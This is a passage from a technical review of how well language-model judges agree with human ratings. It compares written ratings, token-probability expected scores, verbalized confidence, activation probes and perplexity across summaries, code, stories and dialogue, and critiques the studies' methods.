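Chen and colleagues compared this score with written scores from 0 to 100. ChatGPT didn't provide token probabilities, so they used ChatGPT for the written scores and two older models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003, for the probabilities. The comparison therefore changes the model as well as the method. These are sample-level Spearman correlations for the summaries of 20 SummEval articles:

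| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, ChatGPT, greedy | 0.522 | 0.433 | 0.193 | 0.460 |
| Written score, ChatGPT, sampled | 0.458 | 0.412 | 0.221 | 0.392 |
| Yes or no, text-davinci-003 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.329 | 0.281 |
| Yes or no, text-davinci-001 | −0.017 | 0.197 | −0.056 | 0.084 |

ChatGPT's written scores under greedy decoding averaged 0.402 and the probabilities from text-davinci-003 averaged 0.384, with each ahead on two aspects. ChatGPT led by more on machine-written stories (0.499 against 0.379) and slightly on paraphrases (0.465 against 0.444).

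Chen and colleagues conclude that written scores are generally better than probabilities, and suggest that the probabilities did worse partly because they fell within a narrow range. But a narrow range can't by itself lower a Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. More likely reasons are the difference in models and ties among texts that the formula gives a score of 1.

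On pairs of stories that people had rated almost equally, the probabilities from text-davinci-003 had a higher Kendall correlation than ChatGPT's greedy scores (0.279 against 0.168). On the easiest pairs, the probabilities had the lower correlation (0.667 against 0.825). Chen and colleagues suggest that a probability can reflect small differences that are lost in a whole-number score. These figures come from only 200 pairs, divided among three levels of difficulty.

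The study also casts doubt on a surprising result in the GPTScore paper, where text-davinci-001 did far better than text-davinci-003 on FED's whole conversations. Chen and colleagues asked the same two models yes-or-no questions about the same conversations and got the opposite order. Over nine qualities and the overall rating, text-davinci-003 averaged 0.501 and text-davinci-001 averaged 0.404, with the newer model behind only on diversity. Tuning on human feedback therefore can't have ruined the newer model's yes-or-no judgements in general. The more likely cause is the wording of Fu and colleagues' questions or their use of a single fixed answer.

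### The expected score against the most probable rating

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the expected score with the most probable rating from the same model. They used pairs of answers for which the better one was already known: 2,985 from RewardBench, and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. A correct choice counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The expected score did better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

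This table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judge rated each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9. "Explanation" means the judge wrote a brief explanation before the rating.

| Judge | Explanation, most probable | Explanation, expected | No explanation, most probable | No explanation, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
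| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied on 17% of the pairs. The expected score was higher for the better answer in 72% of those ties. Since a tie counts as half a point, breaking them adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, to the accuracy, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

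GPT-4o's most probable ratings still tied on 20% of the pairs with a finer scale of 1 to 99, slightly more than with the coarser scale.

Wang and colleagues also tried lowering the expected score when the model is uncertain, using a penalty based on how far the possible ratings fall below the average. A text that is certain to get a 4 keeps its 4, while one equally likely to get a 3 or a 5 drops to about 3.3. This added only 0.4 points to GPT-4o's accuracy and 0.6 to Llama's.

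#### How explanations narrow the probabilities

The expected score helps less when the model writes an explanation before the rating. After writing that a summary leaves out the main point, a model will give nearly all its probability to a low rating. Those probabilities don't reflect that it might easily have written a more favourable explanation. On a scale rescaled to 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

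This is consistent with Chiang and Lee's finding that explanations help, because they averaged 20 sampled answers, each with its own explanation, whereas Wang and colleagues used one greedily decoded explanation per judgement. Reasoning models always write a long analysis before the verdict, so the probability distribution over their verdicts is probably narrow too.

Small models still needed explanations when they had to choose between two answers shown together. On MT-Bench, Prometheus 2 7B's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without them.

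Probabilities can also help when a judge favours an answer because of its position. Researchers usually ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 in the first order but 0.4 in the second. The two written verdicts conflict, but the average probability is 0.65, so A wins. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, in a test where the judge could declare a tie.

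### Asking the model to write out the probabilities

A model could also write how likely each rating is. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, compared these written probabilities with token probabilities. They had GPT-4o-mini assess 96,800 journal articles that universities had submitted to the UK's national research assessment, which rates work from 1\* to 4\*. The model saw the assessment guidelines and each article's title and abstract. The scores of individual articles no longer exist, so they compared the model's scores with the average score for the department that submitted the article.

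Scores weighted by token probabilities had the highest correlation in 24 of the 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles. They were slightly better overall than ordinary written scores from a prompt that let the model discuss the article first. In the arts and humanities, they had the highest correlation in only three of ten fields.

The written percentages did much worse than the ordinary scores, mainly because they hardly depended on the article. In the health and life sciences, over half of the answers gave the same figures: 10% for 1\*, 20% for 2\*, 40% for 3\* and 30% for 4\*. When the model was asked for a single score for the articles with these figures, it gave 3\* more than 90% of the time.

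Token probabilities also vary between identical requests. In five requests about one article, the probability of 4\* ranged from 8% to 18%, which moved the expected score from 3.08 to 3.18. Thelwall and Yang recommend averaging five such scores.

The study tested one small model with one wording of the request for percentages. Departmental averages are also a crude measure of an article's quality, although this should affect all the methods about equally.

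### Using the model's internal activations

A model computes the probabilities at the end of a prompt from many intermediate values, called activations, which may contain information about quality that the probabilities lose. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish good responses from bad ones using a judge model's activations at the point where it would write its rating.

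Girrbach and colleagues compared the probe with written ratings from 1 to 10, the expected score, and the probability of "yes". The table shows how often each method gave the better of two responses the higher score, averaged over ten benchmarks. The written ratings were often tied, and the researchers broke these ties at random.

| Judge | Written rating | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
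|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

For the first three judges, the expected score did 4 to 6 points better than the written rating. It was no better at predicting the ratings that people or GPT-4 had given to single responses. For Llama, the average Pearson correlation was 0.60 with the expected score and 0.61 with the written rating. The finer score is mainly useful for choosing between responses. The probability of "yes" did worse on single responses, with an average correlation of 0.53 for Llama, because it was nearly always close to 0 or 1.

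The last two rows show how this method can fail. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, didn't follow the instruction to answer with only a number or "yes" or "no", so the probabilities of those answers were meaningless. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3's poor expected scores to badly calibrated probabilities. The rating scale may also contribute. Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits, so "10" begins with the token "1", and a program that reads only the first token would count the highest rating as the lowest. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this.

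The probe gave usable scores for both judges. It needs training examples and access to the model's activations, which commercial services don't provide. The examples don't have to be labelled by human raters, though. Phi-4's probe reached 79% after training on strong models' responses labelled as good and weak models' responses labelled as bad.

A probe trained on one kind of task may not work on another. Gulati and Wunder used probes to find wrong answers to maths problems and compared the results with the probability of "yes" from the same prompt. They tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on two sets of problems. When a person could check only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, the probes caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than that probability did, with a median of 7.4. But every probe was worse at separating right from wrong answers when its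 training data came from the other set of problems. The two sets also differed in some technical settings, so the change of problems may not explain the whole loss.

### Verbalized confidence on newer models

Verbalized confidence is a confidence figure that the model writes in its answer, like the percentages in Thelwall and Yang's study. Hsiao (2026) argues in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that verbalized confidence is now a better source of fine-grained scores than token probabilities on the newest commercial models.

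#### The prompt

Hsiao's basic prompt asks whether a text meets a criterion. The model answers "True" or "False" and gives its confidence from 0 to 100, using a rubric that describes each range. For example, 70 to 84 means good evidence with minor ambiguity. The full prompt adds two parts:

- **A warning about overconfidence.** It begins, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations", and tells the model to look for reasons it might be wrong. It adds that the model is especially overconfident when it answers "False".
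- **A debate with itself.** In a single answer, the model argues for "True", then for "False", and then draws a conclusion.

The warning is the same for every model, regardless of how overconfident it really is.

#### Accuracy and calibration

Hsiao tested 18 models, though not all on the same data. Ten judged 2,700 examples from AggreFact, a collection of nine tasks about whether a source supports a claim. The table, which uses Hsiao's groups, shows balanced accuracy, which gives true and false cases equal weight, and calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and how often the claim was supported.

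| Model | Group | Accuracy, basic prompt | Accuracy, full prompt | Calibration error, basic | Calibration error, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | pre-2025 | 81.3% | 80.2% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| o1 | pre-2025 | 80.6% | 79.2% | 11.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | pre-2025 | 81.7% | 79.3% | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | pre-2025 | 81.3% | 80.1% | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | pre-2025 | 80.7% | 78.0% | 17.7% | 13.5% |
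| GPT-5.2 | post-2025 | 82.4% | 83.0% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | post-2025 | 81.3% | 81.9% | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | post-2025 | 80.9% | 82.0% | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | post-2025 | 81.5% | 82.7% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | post-2025 | 83.3% | 83.0% | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The full prompt improved calibration for all ten models. It lowered the older group's accuracy by 1.8 points on average and raised the newer group's by 0.7. The models also used more of the confidence scale, which leaves fewer ties.

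The group names "pre-2025" and "post-2025" are misleading because the groups divide around the middle of 2025. Three of the five "pre-2025" models came out that year. Hsiao dates GPT-4.1 to April and Gemini 2.5 Pro to June, and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the "post-2025" group, also came out in 2025. With only five models in each group, it is hard to tell whether release date, size or training method matters.

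Hsiao also tested the two additions separately. The warning produced almost all of the improvement in calibration, cutting the error by 4.5 points in the older group and 3.6 in the newer one. The debate alone barely changed the error. Both additions lowered the older group's accuracy.

#### The comparison with G-Eval

Hsiao compared verbalized confidence with G-Eval on SummEval, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT was the only one of the three commercial model families whose newest models still returned token probabilities. The test covered consistency (human expert agreement, alpha = 0.80), coherence (0.55) and relevance (0.40).

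The main measure was robustness to subjectivity. For each method, Hsiao calculated the Kendall correlation with the experts on each aspect and fitted a line to these correlations against the experts' alpha. A flat line means the method does about as well on subjective aspects as on clear-cut ones. G-Eval's line was flatter on the two older models, while the line for verbalized confidence was flatter on the two newer ones. The average correlation of verbalized confidence also rose with each successive GPT model, while G-Eval's went up and down.

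A poor evaluator can also have a flat line. One with a correlation of 0.30 on all three aspects has a flat line, but it is worse on every aspect than one with correlations of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. Each model's line also has only three points, and the aspects differ in more than subjectivity. For example, most of SummEval's consistency ratings are close to 5, so an evaluator has few differences to detect.

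Hsiao has stronger evidence that the full prompt is more robust than the basic one. That result holds for 16 models on SummEval and for nine models on 800 chat responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Neither of these larger tests includes G-Eval, so they don't support the claim that verbalized confidence now outperforms it.

The two methods in the G-Eval comparison also used different prompts. G-Eval's prompt called for a rating from 1 to 5 with no explanation, while Hsiao's full prompt called for a true-or-false answer after a debate. A cleaner test would give GPT-5.4 one prompt and compare its stated confidence with the probability it assigns to "True".

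Hsiao's results are compatible with Thelwall and Yang's. In Thelwall and Yang's study, GPT-4o-mini had to divide 100% among four ratings without a warning or debate, and it mostly repeated one set of figures. Hsiao's models used a detailed rubric to give a single confidence figure, and even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 became better calibrated when the warning was added.

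## Agreement with human ratings across tasks

Most published comparisons of likelihood-based scoring with direct prompting use a different model for each method, and the prompted model is usually the stronger one. When both methods use the same model, the gap in agreement with human ratings is much smaller, and likelihood-based scoring sometimes agrees better. The result also depends on the task and the aspect of quality being rated.

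### News summaries

The G-Eval paper reports SummEval results for GPTScore, listing its model as text-davinci-003. Liu and colleagues also prompted this version of GPT-3.5 for ratings, so three rows of this table use the same model. The figures are Spearman correlations.

| Score | Model | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScore | text-davinci-003 | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
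| Written rating | text-davinci-003 | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.339 | 0.327 | 0.347 |
| Verdict probability | text-davinci-003 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.409 |
| Average of 20 written ratings | GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.536 |

With text-davinci-003, GPTScore agreed with human ratings better than the written ratings did on every aspect. The verdict probability agreed slightly better than GPTScore on three aspects and clearly worse on consistency. Liu and colleagues take G-Eval's lead over GPTScore as evidence that asking for a rating works better, but G-Eval has a clear lead only with GPT-4.

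The comparison may be unfair even between rows that use the same model. Liu and colleagues probably copied GPTScore's figures from Fu and colleagues' paper, since the figures are identical and the G-Eval table gives no Kendall correlations for GPTScore. Fu and colleagues used only 40 randomly chosen samples from SummEval. If Liu and colleagues ran G-Eval on the whole dataset, the two methods were tested on different sets of summaries, and part of the 0.07 gap between GPTScore and the written ratings could be due to chance.

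Liu and colleagues also evaluated factual consistency on the QAGS datasets, with BARTScore as the likelihood-based method. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, BARTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.680, close to GPT-4's 0.685 and well above text-davinci-003's 0.516. On the XSum summaries, BARTScore fell to 0.159, while GPT-4 had 0.537 and text-davinci-003 had 0.406.

Liu and colleagues point out that the CNN/Daily Mail summaries mostly copy from the article, while the XSum summaries mostly rephrase it. This probably explains the difference. A false statement in a copied summary tends to be an unexpected departure from the article's wording, but in a rephrased summary, true statements can be just as unexpected as false ones.

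*Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz, December 2025) also found that probability is informative about news summaries. It used phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to measure the perplexity of SummEval's summaries given their articles, and compared perplexity with readability formulas, word counts and other simple measures. Perplexity correlated most strongly with human ratings of relevance and coherence, and also with GPT models' ratings.

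Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that GPT models rely heavily on statistical features such as a text's probability when they grade. The correlation doesn't prove this, because a good summary may be both probable and highly rated without the probability having caused the rating. In a better test, Hu and colleagues reworded a text with uncommon phrases and found that GPT-3.5's ratings hardly changed, which suggests that the model doesn't rely heavily on probability.

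The GPT models in this study also had different strengths. These are their Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Model | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.20 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with human ratings about twice as well on relevance as on coherence, and the opposite was true of GPT-4.1-nano. A developer who tested these models on relevance alone would pick the one that is worst at judging coherence.

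### Programming tasks

The gap between the two methods is widest on programming tasks. In their software-engineering study, Wang and colleagues tested three tasks: translating code between languages, writing a function from a description, and summarizing what a function does. They took 50 instructions for each task and had three models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, respond to each instruction, for a total of 450 responses.

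Two people who knew the programming languages rated every response from 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues averaged their overall scores. The Spearman correlation between the two raters was 0.831 for code translation, 0.754 for code generation and 0.742 for code summarization. The next table gives each evaluator's Spearman correlation with the averaged scores. ROUGE-L, METEOR and ChrF++ are conventional metrics that measure how much wording a response shares with a reference answer.

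| Score | Model | Translation | Generation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScore | davinci-002 | 0.335 | 0.467 | −0.133 |
| FFLM | davinci-002 | 0.340 | 0.293 | −0.023 |
| Written rating | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.331 | 0.157 | −0.178 |
| Written rating | DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.624 | 0.664 | 0.177 |
| Written rating | GPT-4o | 0.707 | 0.547 | 0.245 |
| Average of 20 ratings (G-Eval) | GPT-4o | 0.690 | 0.607 | 0.233 |
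| ROUGE-L | none | 0.286 | 0.557 | 0.485 |
| METEOR | none | 0.225 | 0.671 | 0.388 |
| ChrF++ | none | 0.313 | 0.640 | 0.473 |

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings agreed with human ratings of code translation much better than GPTScore's did. They conclude that likelihood-based methods are impractical for evaluating software tasks, but they ran GPTScore on davinci-002, an older model without post-training, so the two setups differed in model as well as method.

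The result for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite suggests that much of the gap between direct prompting and GPTScore comes from the model used. This 16-billion-parameter model's written ratings did no better than GPTScore on any of the three tasks, and direct prompting did better only with much larger models. Formatting errors may have made the small model look worse than it was, though, because Wang and colleagues recorded a score of −1 whenever they found no valid rating in an answer.

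A fairer test would run GPTScore on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, whose weights are public, and compare it with that model's own ratings.

#### The reference answer

The evaluators also had different inputs. GPTScore used the reference answer, while the prompted models received only the instruction, the response and the aspects to grade.

The reference answer was very useful for evaluating code generation, where METEOR, which only matches words, had a higher Spearman correlation with human ratings than any of the language models. According to Wang and colleagues, these tasks mostly tested whether a response called the supplied functions correctly, so good answers looked alike. In code translation, by contrast, a correct program can look quite different from the reference.

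The results for GPTScore and FFLM fit this explanation. Both used the same model, but only GPTScore had the reference. GPTScore scored much higher than FFLM on code generation and about the same on translation. Some of GPTScore's 0.467 on code generation probably reflects similarity to the reference.

#### Why both methods failed on code summaries

No language-model evaluator did well on code summarization. Many responses explained the code line by line, although the task asked for a short summary. GPT-4o gave one such response 5 out of 5, while the human average was 2.75. Likelihood-based scores may favour these responses too, because they repeat names from the code, which are easy to predict. The conventional metrics did better because they compared each response with a short reference, which penalized the extra detail.

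With 150 responses, GPTScore's correlation of −0.133 could easily be chance, so it doesn't mean that GPTScore ranked the summaries backwards. Wang and colleagues also seem to have pooled the responses to all 50 instructions, which puts likelihood-based scores at a disadvantage.

#### Choosing between two responses

Wang and colleagues also prompted the models to compare two responses directly. On code translation, GPT-4o agreed with the human preference in 57.3% of cases. When they swapped the order of the responses, it gave the same verdict only 13.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Response order can't affect likelihood-based scoring because it scores each response separately. Individual written ratings also avoid this problem, and Wang and colleagues recommend them over direct comparison.

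### The same model for both methods

FFLM easily beat the rating prompts in Jia and colleagues' test on LLaMa-7B, but that test covered one small model and one aspect. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison, with five open models and eight human-rated datasets covering 34 aspects in total.

The likelihood-based score was the perplexity of a response given only the task. Direct prompting used three prompts of increasing detail. The first was a generic request for a quality score from 1 to 5, the second added the name of the aspect, and the third included a full rubric. None contained a reference answer. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings, averaged over the aspects.

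| Model | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Aspect named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.333 | not reported | not reported | 0.266 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | not available | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |

With a full rubric, written ratings agreed with human ratings more closely than perplexity did on three of the five open models. Perplexity did better on Mistral and Prometheus 2, even though Prometheus 2 was trained specifically for judging. Across the four general-purpose open models, perplexity averaged 0.30, compared with 0.29 for the generic prompt, 0.32 for the prompt naming the aspect and 0.34 for the full rubric.

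The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. With a full rubric, GPT-4-Turbo's ratings were 0.10 ahead of the best open model's, a larger gap than any open model had between its perplexity and its full-rubric ratings. With perplexity scoring, Llama 3 70B was only 0.007 ahead of Llama 3 8B, so likelihood-based scoring may gain less from better models than direct prompting does.

The study put perplexity at a disadvantage because the model never saw the aspect's name, so each response had a single perplexity for all aspects. This may not have reduced perplexity's agreement with human ratings much, since naming the aspect barely helped GPTScore.

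The use of Pearson's coefficient could have lowered the measured agreement more. Average log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −4 correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, so one very improbable text can largely determine the coefficient. If Murugadoss and colleagues used the perplexities without taking logarithms, they may have underestimated how well this method ranks texts.

#### Results by dataset

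The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are also Pearson correlations:

| Dataset | Texts | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK | answers to knowledge questions and problems | 0.448 | 0.365 | 0.408 |
| SummEval | news summaries | 0.408 | 0.345 | 0.376 |
| InstruSum | news summaries that follow special instructions | 0.160 | 0.130 | 0.153 |
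| TheNextChapter | stories | 0.275 | 0.193 | 0.340 |
| Hanna | stories | 0.237 | 0.232 | 0.318 |
| OpinSummEval | summaries of reviews | 0.179 | 0.316 | 0.328 |
| Topical-Chat | conversations | 0.189 | 0.421 | 0.426 |
| ROSCOE | step-by-step reasoning | 0.159 | 0.294 | 0.392 |

The prompting results probably include GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which have no perplexity scores, so this isn't a strict comparison of the two methods. Perplexity still agreed more closely with human ratings on SummEval and FLASK.

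Direct prompting outperformed likelihood-based scoring most on conversation and reasoning tasks. Dull replies are often very probable, and a wrong reasoning step can be worded almost exactly like a right one, with only one number changed.

Perplexity's lead on FLASK is surprising because many FLASK questions require knowledge or problem solving. Murugadoss and colleagues warn that high correlations on a few aspects of writing quality may have raised the average.

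### Open-ended requests

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a case in which likelihood-based scores from weak models agreed with human preferences better than ratings from a strong one. Twenty-five annotators compared each of 500 pairs of responses to 50 open-ended requests, which have many good answers (for example, a request for a metaphor about time). The likelihood-based scores came from the perplexities of 56 open models, and the ratings came from GPT-4o and Prometheus. For each evaluator, the researchers correlated the difference between its scores for the two responses with the human preference.

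The table shows Spearman correlations for three of the 56 models and for GPT-4o's ratings of overall quality. The last two columns cover the 325 pairs that annotators most often called similar in quality and the 325 pairs they disagreed about most.

| Score | All pairs | Similar quality | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.409 | 0.289 | 0.242 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.431 | 0.277 | 0.271 |
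| Perplexity, Tulu 3 70B | 0.463 | 0.360 | 0.319 |
| Written rating, GPT-4o | 0.239 | 0.204 | 0.032 |

All 56 models beat GPT-4o on the full set, with correlations from 0.314 to 0.463. Model strength can't explain this result, since one of them, Qwen2.5 0.5B, is far less capable than GPT-4o.

When annotators rated single responses from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's scores correlated more strongly with the average human rating (0.434) than the perplexity of Qwen2.5 72B (0.380) or Qwen3 32B (0.367) did.

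Much of this reversal probably comes from how the two tests group the responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of some requests producing more predictable text than others. The single ratings pool responses to all 50 requests, so that effect remains. Ties may also have lowered GPT-4o's results on pairs.

*Artificial Hivemind* suggests that likelihood-based scoring is more competitive when a developer wants to pick the better of two drafts than when they want to know whether a draft is good enough to publish. Averaging repeated ratings or using the verdict probability to break ties might have reduced the method's lead over GPT-4o.

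### Short stories

Neither method did well in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), a study of creative writing. The study collected human ratings of 200 short stories on 11 dimensions, including fluency, surprise and overall creativity. People had written half of the stories for a Reddit forum, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other half.

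The perplexities came from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which scored the stories without their prompts, so they measure only each story's prior probability. Over all 200 stories, their strongest Spearman correlations with human ratings were −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration (richness of detail), so readers slightly preferred more predictable stories.

Tutone and colleagues compared the written ratings from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with human ratings for the 100 human-written stories only. Kendall's correlation coefficient was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

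The figures of 0.31 and 0.23 come from different models, stories and correlation coefficients, so they do not show that direct prompting agrees better with human ratings. Kendall's coefficient is usually smaller than Spearman's on the same data, which would favour the written ratings, but the differences in models and stories could matter more.

#### Ratings at the top of the scale

The judge's ratings were useless for comparing the AI-written stories. The judge gave them all 5 out of 5 on six dimensions, including creativity, so correlation with human ratings can't be calculated for those dimensions. The table shows some of the average ratings.

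| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

Readers found little difference between the two groups, and none of it was statistically significant in these four rows, but the judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions. A log-probability has no such upper limit short of certainty, so it would still have ranked the AI stories, though not necessarily in the order readers preferred.

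#### Perplexity against the same model's ratings

Tutone and colleagues also computed perplexity with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and correlated it with the model's own ratings of the stories. The correlation was negative for all 11 dimensions, and stronger for originality and novelty than for surprise and creativity. The model therefore tended to give more predictable stories higher ratings for originality.

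This comparison holds the model fixed, but it doesn't show which method agrees better with people. The AI stories may also account for much of the pattern if they were both more predictable and higher rated. Among those stories alone, perplexity had a very weak positive correlation with the judge's ratings.

#### Limits of the human ratings

Noise in the human ratings probably lowered the correlations for both methods. The 115 readers gave 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. If one reader's rating had a reliability of 0.3, the average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.49, and even a perfect evaluator's scores would correlate with that average at only 0.70.

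The language of the stories may have added more noise. Readers could choose between English and Italian versions, and 91% were native Italian speakers, so many probably rated a translation. Their fluency ratings may have little to do with the fluency of the English text.

### Aspects that reverse the order

Murugadoss and colleagues give results for several individual aspects. These Pearson correlations are averages over their models:

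| Aspect | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Aspect named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| Readability | 0.731 | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.341 |
| Completeness | 0.764 | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Harmlessness | 1.000 | 0.486 | 0.749 | 0.928 |
| Naturalness | 0.274 | 0.454 | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Insightfulness | 0.266 | 0.327 | 0.444 | 0.339 |
| Metacognition | 0.374 | 0.454 | 0.436 | 0.330 |

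Perplexity did best on readability and fluency, where common wording and correct grammar are part of what people rate. Written ratings did better on insightfulness and naturalness. Naturalness concerns whether a response sounds like something a person would say, rather than how probable the text is.

The perfect score for harmlessness isn't credible as a general result. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that it reflects training against harmful output. A very small sample is a more likely cause, because with only two texts Pearson's coefficient is always 1 or −1 unless a score is tied. Over the other six aspects in the table, perplexity still leads slightly, with an average of 0.47 compared with 0.42 to 0.45 for the three prompts.

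The advantage of likelihood-based scoring on fluency depends on which model is prompted for ratings. On SummEval, directly prompting GPT-4 gave a fluency correlation with human ratings of 0.506 in the G-Eval paper, compared with 0.403 for GPTScore with text-davinci-003. Likelihood-based scoring may be better than prompting for getting fluency scores from a small model, but not better than prompting a strong one.

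Perplexity can be almost useless for aspects that depend on facts or logic. For groundedness in Topical-Chat, which is whether a reply uses the facts supplied for the conversation, perplexity's correlation with human ratings was 0.007 using Llama 3 8B and 0.011 using Phi-3. When the same models gave ratings with a full rubric, the correlations reached 0.180 and 0.249. BARTScore's result on the copied CNN/Daily Mail summaries shows that probability can track factual consistency, but only when a correct text stays close to the wording of its source.

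Direct prompting also has a weakness on these aspects, because the judge has to know the right answer. On logical correctness in FLASK, GPT-4-Turbo's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.68, twice Llama 3 70B's 0.34. The weaker models gave high scores to most of the wrong answers.

### Using an evaluator on a new task

Neither method is consistent enough to use on a new task without collecting some human ratings first. In Murugadoss and colleagues' results, the correlation with human ratings ranged across datasets from 0.159 to 0.448 for perplexity and from 0.153 to 0.426 for ratings with a full rubric, and the two methods did well on different datasets. In the software-engineering study, the correlation for GPT-4o's ratings was 0.707 on code translation but only 0.245 on code summarization.

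An evaluator's agreement with human ratings can depend heavily on who wrote the text. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge of overall quality. Its ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.632 with human ratings on responses written by people, but −0.001 on responses written by a language model. A developer who had checked this judge only on human writing would have missed the problem. The researchers got better results by including six responses with their human ratings in the prompt, though this also requires some human rating.

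Agreement between model judges can't replace a comparison with human ratings. Wang and colleagues compared ratings from DeepSeek-V2.5 with those from three methods that used GPT-4o. On code summarization, two of the four evaluators correlated at 0.79 with each other, but none correlated above 0.25 with human ratings. They may all have rated the same overlong explanations highly.

A small set of human ratings is enough to catch a failure this large. With 100 rated texts, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.63, which is narrow enough to distinguish a working evaluator from one with no correlation, but not 0.50 from 0.55. The texts should come from the systems the developer plans to evaluate. If the evaluator will be used to choose between responses to the same request, the developer should compute the correlation within each source.

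## Effects of prompt wording, rating scale and language

In likelihood-based scoring, the prompt only changes how probable a fixed text is, so a new instruction may leave the ranking of the texts unchanged. Rewording a direct prompt can change what the model judges and how strictly, because the prompt sets the question and the range of possible answers.

### Instructions and demonstrations in GPTScore

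Fu and colleagues ran GPTScore with no instruction, with an instruction that names the aspect, and with both that instruction and demonstrations. They report no results with demonstrations for summaries. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings, averaged over their models. BAGEL and SFRES are data-to-text datasets.

| Data | Aspect | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and demonstrations |
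|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Coherence | 0.380 | 0.402 | |
| SummEval | Consistency | 0.404 | 0.414 | |
| SummEval | Fluency | 0.358 | 0.372 | |
| SummEval | Relevance | 0.313 | 0.322 | |
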